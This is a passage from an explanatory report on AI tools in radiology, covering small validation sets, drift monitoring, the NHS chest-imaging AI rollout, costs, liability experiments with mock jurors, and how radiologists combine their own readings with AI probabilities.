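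A large number of scans doesn't help if few of them show the disease. The Indiana set had 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals caught 38 of these, or 97.4%, and the true figure could plausibly be between 86.5% and 99.9%. Because Zech and colleagues chose the cut-off to catch 38 of the 39, it depended on the second-lowest score among the pneumonia cases. A single odd X-ray could therefore have changed the specificity a lot.

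Published tests can be even smaller. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections*, a 2026 study, used an outside test set of 30. Even if all 30 had had the disease and a tool had detected 27, its true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 74% to 98%.

### After the tool goes live

Passing the test once is not enough, because the hospital will buy new scanners, change its scanning protocols and install new versions of the software. These changes can gradually make the tool less accurate, a problem called drift. Under the ACR guidance, hospitals should watch for drift and define stop rules for when they will switch a tool off.

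A hospital can get the quickest warning signs without knowing the correct diagnosis for each scan. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends tracking whether the tool's inputs and outputs stay stable compared with the period when it was installed. If a tool normally flags 15% of 1,000 scans a month, chance alone will usually keep the monthly figure between about 13% and 17%. A month at 20% needs an explanation, which might be a new scanner or simply more sick patients. The tool can also lose accuracy while the figure stays steady, because extra false alarms can offset extra misses.

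A slower check compares the AI results with the radiologists' reports. Language models now make this possible for very large numbers of scans. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to extract the findings from the reports on 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc's brain-bleed software had flagged 13,569 of these scans. Walter Wiggins, who directs clinical AI at the radiology group Radiology Partners, told Radiology Business that the same technique can test a tool before installation.

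The ACR offers this kind of check nationally through its Assess-AI registry. Participating hospitals submit the AI results, the report text with identifying details removed, and information about the scan and the patient. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each report for the finding the AI looks for, such as a brain bleed, and the registry calculates how often the report and the AI agree. Each hospital can then compare its rate with a national benchmark and with similar hospitals. The registry covers 12 uses so far, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and bone age.

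The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth", partly because the language model can misread a report. A more serious problem is that radiologists who use the tool have usually seen its result before they sign. If they start to accept its mistakes, agreement rises and is recorded in the registry as an improvement. In a department like Urbanside's breast section, where radiologists dismissed nearly every mark, agreement would be poor however accurate the tool was. Hospitals could get a less biased measure by hiding the AI result on a small random share of scans, at least where a delayed flag would do no harm.

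A hospital can gain official recognition for its AI testing process without showing that its tools are accurate. To be recognised under the ACR's ARCH-AI programme, a hospital must attest that local experts assess each model on local data and that it keeps an inventory of its models, according to ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*. The criteria set no minimum accuracy or number of scans. A formal accreditation programme is in preparation, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the ACR's Council is expected to vote on it in spring 2027.

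The ACR has also added a calculator to its online catalogue of AI products. The ACR says the calculator predicts a tool's errors from how common the disease is among a hospital's patients. It presumably uses the tool's published sensitivity and specificity, which are the figures most likely to change at a new hospital, so it is more useful once the hospital has measured them on its own patients.

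A hospital that keeps its original test scans and their labels can run each new software version on them in an afternoon and see which answers changed. Those scans can't show how the software performs on a new scanner, so the hospital has to collect new ones from that machine.

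## How do cost, software, staffing and liability affect whether radiologists use AI?

A tool that passes a hospital's accuracy test can still take a year or more to reach radiologists, who may then ignore it. Contracts, incompatible software and staff shortages mostly delay or prevent installation. Extra reading time, results scattered across several programs and fear of lawsuits matter more after installation, when a tool can run on every scan without affecting any report. The best evidence on installation comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) set out to introduce AI for chest scans in about half its hospital organisations at once.

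### England's timetable

In July 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which offered £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and chest CTs. The money went to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals). The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts.

For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied the programme between March and September 2024. They held 51 interviews with hospital staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part, and the researchers looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. One of the two missing networks was having extensive trouble with its tool and had no time to take part, so the study may make the process look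 a little smoother than it was.

| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networks sign contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First trusts use the software on patients | December 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Trusts using it by November 2024 | | 24 of 66 |
| Trusts using it by June 2025 | | 43 of 66 |

Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reports that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. A year and a half after the planned start, 23 trusts still weren't using the software.

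### Where the time went

Choosing a product caused the first delay. Suppliers had to meet national requirements on medical devices, data protection and cyber security before they could bid, and each network then received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. The bids included many technical documents, and few suppliers had adapted their plans to the hospitals' computer systems. The ten networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers that had bid. Losing suppliers then contacted every network. Some wanted feedback, but others alleged bias or brought legal challenges.

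A network could choose a product but had no authority to sign a contract for its trusts. Some networks appointed one trust to contract for all of them, and in others each trust signed its own contract. This added several weeks.

Connecting the software was harder. Hospitals usually keep images in one system and the worklist and reports in another. The AI tool has to collect each scan from the archive and put its result where the radiologist will see it. If it also reorders the queue, it has to change the worklist. Trusts in the same network often had systems from different companies, so technicians had to repeat the connection at each one. One network had already standardised its systems, so it could do the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common archive, which delayed this tool but should make the next one easier to install.

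Each trust also had to approve the software's data protection and patient safety. The trusts had their own committees and forms, and many were unwilling or unable to accept paperwork in another trust's format. Some committees met so rarely that finished applications had to wait. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting and went through the hazards there, which sped up the approval.

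Interviewees said a dedicated project manager made an important difference. Without one, hospital staff chased approvals and arranged meetings on top of their usual work. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the project's evaluators, health economist Kevin Herbert said some staff, including clinicians, were taken off their regular duties entirely. Their inexperience with running such projects sometimes delayed the start.

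These obstacles did not depend on the software's accuracy or radiologists' opinions of it. For example, radiologists at a trust without a signed contract had no AI results to check or dismiss.

It is hard to tell whether other countries do better. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, reviewed 114 studies of AI in diagnostic radiology from around the world. Only six evaluated how hospitals introduced the tools, and none of those covered how hospitals bought them. The review found barriers similar to those in England, including organisations unprepared for the technical demands, too little training and a lack of guidance. A hospital buying its own tool would avoid negotiating within a network, but it would still have to connect and approve the tool.

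### Running, but is anyone using it?

Training came just before the software went live. Eight of the English networks planned to train a few "super users" who would then train their colleagues. Trainers told staff to finish their own assessment before opening the AI result and to put their own judgment ahead of the AI's. Some staff still lacked confidence afterwards and would have liked practice cases. Senior doctors worried about who would be accountable if a condition was missed, which the training did not address.

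Checking who had been trained was also difficult. One hospital did not set access to the imaging system individually, so it kept a log of trained staff instead. Staff there recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the users change more often.

The software has since spread. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG, reports that 64 trusts were using AI by July 2026 and that it supported one in three chest X-rays in England. Those trusts are about half the total. The share of X-rays may be lower partly because some networks limited the software to certain patients, such as those referred by a GP.

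"Supported" presumably means only that the software processed the X-ray, whether or not a radiologist opened the result.

The evaluators did find that staff liked the tools, which they described as a reassuring second pair of eyes after their own checks. But with the tools in use, the number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the evaluators could not say why. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the software's effects, and the ability to do so had apparently not been a criterion for funding.

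A hospital also needs someone to look after the tool for as long as it is in use, because the supplier may not do so. One trust had to stop using its software when the supplier went bankrupt.

### Who pays and who gains

The £21 million is about £320,000 for each of the 66 trusts. In June 2026 the government promised another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). If all of it went to the 60 or so acute trusts outside the first programme, each would get a similar amount. National funding makes the purchase easier, but a trust that later has to renew the licence from its own budget will need to weigh the cost against spending on staff and scanners.

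The evaluators calculated that overall costs were lower with AI than in the period just before it, and that patients' health was better, though the gain in quality-adjusted life years was negligible. Trusts' records of installation spending had notable gaps. The saving is also uncertain because some trusts were changing other things at the same time, such as their reporting codes and how they shared out the reading. Ramsay and colleagues found that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on, so a before-and-after comparison can include those improvements in the AI's apparent effect.

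The government says radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans with the technology, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". This claim is weaker because an average for all scans should be shorter than the time for the hardest ones, with or without AI.

LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial at five English trusts, tested AI that flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them early. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis.

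A suspicious X-ray usually leads to a CT scan, so a faster report helps little if the next free CT slot is a week away. In the NHS evaluation, results were better at trusts without major shortages of CT capacity. Trusts can also adjust the software's cut-off to control how many extra CTs it leads to, so which X-rays count as abnormal may depend partly on how many scanner slots are free.

The value for money of software that marks nodules on CT seems to depend on the patients. *Cost effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans* (2026) used a model to compare radiologists' reading with and without the software. For people being screened, AI-assisted reading was cheaper and better. For patients who had symptoms, or whose nodules were found on a scan done for another reason, unaided reading might be better value. The model's inputs came from limited evidence, and its developers advise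 caution.

AI changes radiologists' working days the most, but they may gain nothing financially. Suppose a radiologist reads CTs for ten hours a day at ten minutes each, or 60 scans. If a tool adds one minute to each scan, she can read only 54 or 55 in the same time. A radiologist paid per scan would lose about 9% of her income, and one with a daily target of 60 would finish an hour late. The extra minute may still be worthwhile if it catches a cancer, but the benefit goes to the patient, and perhaps to an insurer that avoids paying for treatment at a later stage.

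Payment can overcome this resistance even when a tool has little medical value. This seems to have happened with computer-aided detection for mammograms after Medicare began covering it.

### Several tools on one scan

Most of the evidence on AI in radiology concerns one tool at a time, but a hospital may buy several. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT for a lung nodule. One tool writes its findings into the image archive, another puts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. The results arrive at different points in the reading, and each tool has its own definition of "urgent".

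The article relies on Lior Eshel, who says that the first AI tool a hospital installs makes a real difference, while the second brings a smaller gain and adds another connection to maintain, another stream of alerts and another confidence score. His company sells a platform for combining results from different tools, so he has an interest in making the problem sound bad, but his account is plausible.

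False alarms also add up across tools. One tool that wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans might be acceptable. But with five such tools, each looking for a different disease and making unrelated errors, radiologists would be interrupted by at least one false flag on about 23% of healthy scans (1 − 0.95⁵). If opening and judging each result took 20 seconds, the five would take up more than half of the three minutes that Urbanside's breast radiologists had for each patient.

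Separate tools also undermine triage. If one marks a suspected brain bleed as urgent and another marks a possible fracture, the radiologist still has to decide which to read first. One NHS network avoided some of this by sorting scans into "critical", "high" and "standard" on its ordinary worklist. A hospital with several tools would need someone to assign findings to these groups and update the rules whenever it bought another tool.

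### The radiologist signs either way

The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, even if she never opened the AI result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of ethical and legal rules, notes that the law has traditionally held clinicians liable, but that opaque software complicates this because nobody may be able to show why an error happened. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article from 2020, reports that courts in Britain and Ireland had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

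Radiologists could be sued over missed findings long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An AI mark makes a case harder to defend, because the software had pointed out the abnormality before the radiologist signed the report.

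### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' views of a radiologist's liability. They asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient was treated late and died. The researchers varied what the participants heard about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

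| What jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI found nothing either | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI found nothing either, and jurors heard its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In court, radiologists who missed something the AI had found did 15 to 17 percentage points worse than those who had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they did about as well as those without AI, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

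The software protected radiologists more when jurors heard its *false omission rate*, the share of unflagged cases in which the disease is present. In the invented chest example from earlier, the tool left 730 scans unflagged and 10 of those patients had a nodule, a rate of 1.4%. A low rate may persuade jurors that a bleed the software also missed was hard to see. A radiologist whose software flagged the bleed can't use that argument.

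Despite these figures, AI could still make radiologists legally safer, because a good tool should also reduce the number of misses. Suppose the AI flagged every bleed that a radiologist still missed, patients sued over the same share of misses as before, and real juries decided as these participants did. The radiologist would then have to miss about 23% fewer bleeds to lose no more cases than without AI (1 − 56.3/72.9). For lung cancer the figure is about 19%. A tool would not achieve that reduction if radiologists dismissed its marks without looking at them, and each dismissed mark on a real cancer could become evidence against them.

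The participants read summaries with far less detail than a real trial provides, and they didn't have to agree on a verdict as a jury does. The differences between the groups are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

A second experiment suggests that the order of reading affects how people judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had flagged a brain CT. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI result.

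The routine at Urbanside, where radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI result, may therefore help them in court as well as in diagnosis. But looking at the images again after seeing the result takes time, which busy departments are short of. A record of two readings also wouldn't show whether the second was a careful search or a glance.

*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) quotes a team member as saying that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Both experiments measured jurors' opinions, and neither shows that radiologists accept more flags as a result. Urbanside's breast radiologists dismissed nearly all their marks, so fear of being sued evidently influenced them less than time pressure and constant false alarms.

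Other experiments suggest the pressure extends beyond scans. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that US evidence shows lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject such advice. They ran their own experiment to compare this with countries where court-appointed experts decide, since experts may know better than jurors how often an AI is wrong.

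Legal uncertainty can also discourage doctors from opening a tool at all. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of software that recommends drugs. The physicians said they would avoid using its output if it left their legal position unclear. Radiologists may have less choice, since an AI's mark can be on file whether or not they look at it.

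Doctors are now asking for protection from liability for AI mistakes, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The effect on radiologists would depend on whom it covered. If it protected only those who followed the software, they would have even more reason to accept a doubtful flag. If it also covered those who recorded a reason for overruling the software, they could reject a false alarm with less fear, though recording the reason would add to the time each scan takes.

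## Should a radiologist rely on an accurate AI tool whose result cannot be checked?

A radiologist can often check a result without knowing how the software reached it. The chest radiologists at Urbanside could look at a circled spot and see whether it was a nodule. A single bone age for the whole hand, or a probability of disease for a whole X-ray, gives a radiologist much less to check. If that number contradicts her own reading, she has to decide how much weight to give the tool's past accuracy against what she sees.

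Some philosophers and developers think a good record of accuracy is enough to justify relying on a tool. Others want doctors to have reasons they can assess, and a third group would divide the work between radiologists and AI so that the question seldom comes up. In the largest experiment, radiologists gave too little weight to advice from an accurate AI tool and were still misled by it in some cases, so accurate AI advice doesn't by itself make radiologists more accurate.

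### Relying on a tested tool

A leader of AI research at Urbanside saw no need for explanations as long as users could see that a tool performed well. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the philosophical version of this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician may use a black box's output once the device has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and other devices. Supporters, including the philosopher Alex John London, note that doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that they do.

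Supporters of this view also distrust explanations. A heatmap doesn't show what in the red area affected the network's result, so the radiologist tends to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. An explanation produced afterwards may also sound plausible but have little to do with the network's calculation. Holm replies that useful explanations can simplify, as the ideal gas law does, and that better methods may come. For now, the experiments with heatmaps and written reasons support the critics of explanations.

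Holding AI tools to the standard for drugs would require more evidence than most of them have. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, whereas most tests of AI measure only how the software performs. The equivalent for AI would be a trial of patients whose radiologists used the tool, such as the Swedish screening trial. Unlike a drug, which is the same substance in every hospital, an AI tool can also lose accuracy on a new scanner. The version of the view that Holm quotes does require tests in many different populations and proof that patients do better, but very few authorised devices have that evidence.

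Holm argues that even such evidence is not enough when doctor and patient choose a treatment together. In an example he takes from other philosophers, an AI ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. A doctor who can tell her only that the system is accurate can't explain why it ranked this operation above the alternatives.

This objection has less force in radiology, because a radiologist usually reports what a scan shows and another doctor discusses treatment with the patient. If software estimates a child's bone age at 9 years and 10 months, parents deciding about growth hormone would gain little from learning which pixels led to that figure. It would help them more to know how far off the figure might be, which validation can measure. Holm himself accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a tool purely because of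 its tested accuracy.

### Asking for reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue for explanations on the basis of what doctors gain from them. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and an AI recommends another. She can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. If she had simply deferred to a black-box AI, this patient would have received the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing that could help later patients.

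They also describe the dilemma of a doctor who disagrees with a black box that is more accurate than she is. If she keeps her own opinion, she knowingly takes the option more likely to be wrong. If she defers, she rejects her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, and so gives up some of her integrity, by which they mean loyalty to her own convictions.

The integrity argument is the weaker half of the dilemma. Doctors accept laboratory results every day without being able to reconstruct them. If a radiologist has good evidence that the software estimates bone age more accurately than she does, she is acting on her own conviction when she reports its figure. She can explain why she trusted the software, even though she can't identify the bone she misread.

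Lim and colleagues treat transparency as one advantage to weigh against others, such as accuracy, not as a condition for using AI. They count an explanation only if it closely matches how the model works, and they concede that such an explanation may be impossible for any black box accurate enough to be worth using. They also warn against adding a language model that writes a convincing justification for whatever the first model concluded, which they compare to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Taehee Lee's experiment in Seoul supports this warning, because better-argued rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

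Their examples come mostly from treatment decisions, where a doctor can look up a reason such as ethnicity. A network's reason for a bone age would be a pattern of pixel values. The lung tool's circles and BoneXpert's separate bone ages came without reasons, but radiologists could check them. For reading scans, a result broken into parts that a radiologist can check may be more useful than an account of how the network reached it.

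Checking also takes time, and Lim and colleagues accept that in an emergency the delay can outweigh the benefit of checking. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance crew arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

### When two opinions beat the better one

A radiologist using a good tool is not necessarily as accurate as the better of the two alone, though people often assume so. Suppose a radiologist and a tool answer the same yes/no question on 1,000 scans, and she is right on 850 and the tool on 900. The result of combining them depends on whether they make the same mistakes. These invented figures show two possibilities.

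| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Only the tool right | 135 | 70 |
| Only the radiologist right | 85 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| **Final answers that are right if she** | | |
| always sides with the tool | 900 | 900 |
| picks the right answer in half of disagreements | 875 | 875 |
| picks the right answer in three-quarters of disagreements | 930 | about 898 |

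If the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the two disagree on 220 scans, and the tool is right on 135 of them, or 61%. She improves on the tool only if she picks the right answer in more than 61% of those disagreements. If they share most of their mistakes, the tool is right in 78% of the disagreements, so a radiologist who picks correctly in 75% of them does slightly worse than one who always accepts the tool's answer.

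The tool's overall accuracy of 90% is therefore a poor guide when the tool and the radiologist disagree. In those cases it is right 61% or 78% of the time, and a hospital that tests only the software won't know which figure applies.

A radiologist who can't check an AI tool's result can still use her confidence in her own reading to decide when to rely on the tool. If she is usually right when she feels certain and often wrong when she hesitates, she can keep her confident answers and take the tool's answer on the rest. The tool doesn't have to explain its results for this to work.

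### What 227 radiologists did with a probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what radiologists do with an AI result they cannot check. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. About 14% of the radiologists worked in the United States. The researchers gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, a version of CheXpert (Irvin and colleagues, 2019), showed a probability for each disease but did not mark a location or give a reason.

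Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's history, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, or all three. They used a slider to rate how likely each possible finding was, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most read each case only once. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. A third group of 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

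Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard. They saw both the X-ray and the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

By this standard the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's without improving their accuracy on average. Giving them the patient's history, which the AI had never seen, reduced their error by 4%.

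On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a confident result that a finding was absent, or when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability, or when they had been confident that nothing was there.

Over all their cases, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve, so neither is a reliable way to choose who should get the tool. Chance can make it look as if the AI helps weaker readers, because a radiologist who has an unlucky session without AI will probably do better in the next one, with or without it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a finding that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the AI, which fits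 the arithmetic above.

The experiment judged accuracy by agreement with five experts, so it can't show that the AI was right about a patient when it differed from them. The readers also knew that the cases were old, so no patient depended on their answers. However, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the readers did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who first read the scans.

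### Too little weight, and sometimes the wrong direction

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate raises the odds from the usual 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, she multiplies her own odds of 2/3 by 3.9 and arrives at 72%. But both estimates may be based on the same shadow. In that case the AI has added little, and the true chance might be about 35%.

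The researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. In their best-fitting model,

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI factor)^0.26

A person who gave both sources full weight would have exponents of 1. With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example ends up with odds of about 0.99, or a probability of about 50%. This is ten points above her initial estimate, which she should have lowered slightly.

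Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. If that evidence is good, a radiologist who makes only this error still moves towards the right answer, though not far enough, so she does no worse than she would without the AI. She can move towards the wrong answer if she counts twice the evidence that she and the AI share. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more would therefore correct the neglect but could make the double counting worse.

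These results seem to conflict with experiments in which people followed wrong advice too readily, such as one in which some medical students and junior doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis of lung disease. Part of the difference is in what the experiments measured. A reader who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight still moves towards it when it is wrong, so if the researchers chose many cases with wrong advice, the harm from following it will outweigh the benefit. The form of the advice also differed, and a definite diagnosis is easier to adopt whole than a probability. The students and junior doctors also had less skill to help them judge the advice.

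It is uncertain how far the findings apply to current tools, because the August 2026 version of the paper still relies on a 2019 model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect, so the error is not unique to these radiologists. Lee's readers in Seoul used a much newer model, but his team measured how often they accepted its suggestions, not how much weight they gave them. Giving a stronger tool too little weight would do more harm, but radiologists might also give such a tool more weight. That may have happened with the clot software, where they rejected fewer alerts after the first year.

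### Giving people and AI separate cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their own readings with AI advice, a hospital can stop asking them to do it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol recommended this in an editorial in *Radiology*. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes radiologists today as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". He and Topol propose three arrangements. The AI can do the first part of the job, such as gathering the patient's history from the records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can read the scan first and leave the report and follow-up suggestions to the AI. Or the hospital can divide the cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

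In the first two arrangements, the radiologist can check the output by comparing a summary with the records or a draft report with her own reading. Only dividing the cases removes the result she can't check.

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. They calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimated probability of disease, by weighing mistakes against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and seldom a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. If radiologists had correctly combined that estimate with their own judgment, using both would have been the best choice for many more cases.

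In an invented example, the tool with 900 right answers reports high confidence on 700 scans and gets 686 of them right. It reports low confidence on the other 300 and gets 214 right. If the radiologist is equally accurate on both groups, she gets 255 of those 300 right. If she reads only those scans and the tool handles the rest, together they get 941 right, more than either would alone, and she never has to judge an AI result.

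The gain disappears if scans that are hard for the tool are also hard for the radiologist. If she gets only 210 of the 300 right, the divided system gets 896 right, slightly fewer than the tool alone. A hospital would have to measure radiologists' accuracy on these scans before dividing the work, and again after installing a new scanner, which can change the tool's confidence as well as its accuracy.

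Dividing cases between the tool and radiologists also means that nobody notices the tool's confident mistakes, of which there are 14 in the example. A tool made mistakes of this kind in Germany, where radiologists found cancers in mammograms it had labelled normal. Sweden's screening trial guarded against them by still having a person read every mammogram.

A milder way to divide the work is selective prediction, in which the tool shows a result only when its confidence is high. This would hide the intermediate probabilities that did harm in the chest X-ray experiment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found an overall benefit but also more missed cases, which is a reason for caution in hospitals that want the software mainly to guard against missed disease.

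### The cost in time and skill

AI advice slowed the radiologists in the experiment by about 4%, or roughly seven seconds on a reading of nearly three minutes. A thorough check takes longer, and if the radiologist in the first example spent three minutes on each of her 220 disagreements with the tool, she would need 11 hours. If she chose correctly three times in four, she would get 30 more right answers than by deferring to the tool, or one for every 22 minutes of checking. Spending 22 minutes is reasonable for a possible cancer but not for a bone age that is two months off. If she and the tool shared most of their mistakes, they would disagree less often and checking would take four and a half hours. She would then end up slightly less accurate than if she had deferred.

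Loss of skill is harder to measure. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 radiation oncology staff for a year while their hospital system introduced software that proposes radiation doses. These staff plan cancer treatment and do not diagnose from scans. Planning became about 15% faster and the staff grew more confident. Some months later, one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted approving plans too quickly. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud, so it shows what they noticed and feared better than how much skill they lost.

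Any loss of skill would matter more with a tool that can't be checked, because a radiologist who no longer reads bone ages can't tell when the software starts to go wrong. Relying on the tool therefore requires somebody to keep reading without it. Dividing cases between AI and radiologists creates a similar problem for residents, who learn on routine scans. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, but the doctor reads first when residents are learning. Lim and colleagues think explanations of the AI's results would help doctors keep their skills. They cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the task.

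### If the tool beats most radiologists

The 2019 chest model already outperformed more than three-quarters of the radiologists in the experiment. Suppose a later tool is right on 980 of 1,000 scans, a radiologist is still right on 850, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 164 scans, and the tool would be right on 147 of those. To do better than the tool, she would have to choose correctly in more than nine in ten of the disagreements. If she chose correctly in half of them, she would be right on 915 scans, 65 fewer than if she had always accepted the tool's result.

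At that point, requiring reasons means giving up many correct diagnoses. Lim and colleagues could accept this, because they allow greater accuracy to outweigh transparency. But an explanation would have to make the radiologist very good at choosing when to rely on the tool to make up for the loss.

Under the Validation View, most radiologists should report the tool's answer unless they know something it could not have used, such as a bone disease that makes the usual age standards meaningless. Radiologists who are better than the tool are exceptions, but they can't know they are better without regular feedback on their own readings. Dividing cases between AI and radiologists would require hospitals and courts to accept reports that no radiologist has checked. Topol and Rajpurkar want pilot programmes first, with openly shared results, and suggest that independent bodies might certify AI for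 clinical use. Rajpurkar told RSNA that no general system can yet handle the range of tasks expected of a senior resident.

For bone age, there is already a good case for relying on the software because it has compared well with single readers, and a radiologist can still look at the X-ray for signs of disease. If her hospital's own test of the software gives similar results, she should normally report its figure and change it only for a specific reason. If her estimate is far from the software's and the difference determines whether the child's bone age is normal, a second person should read the X-ray without seeing the software's figure.

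A radiologist should rely less on an AI tool that gives only a probability for a chest X-ray, without an explanation. She often has information about the patient that the tool lacks, and a wrong result can lead her to miss a serious illness. If she was already unsure, she should take a low probability as some reassurance, but a middling one is no reason to change her mind.
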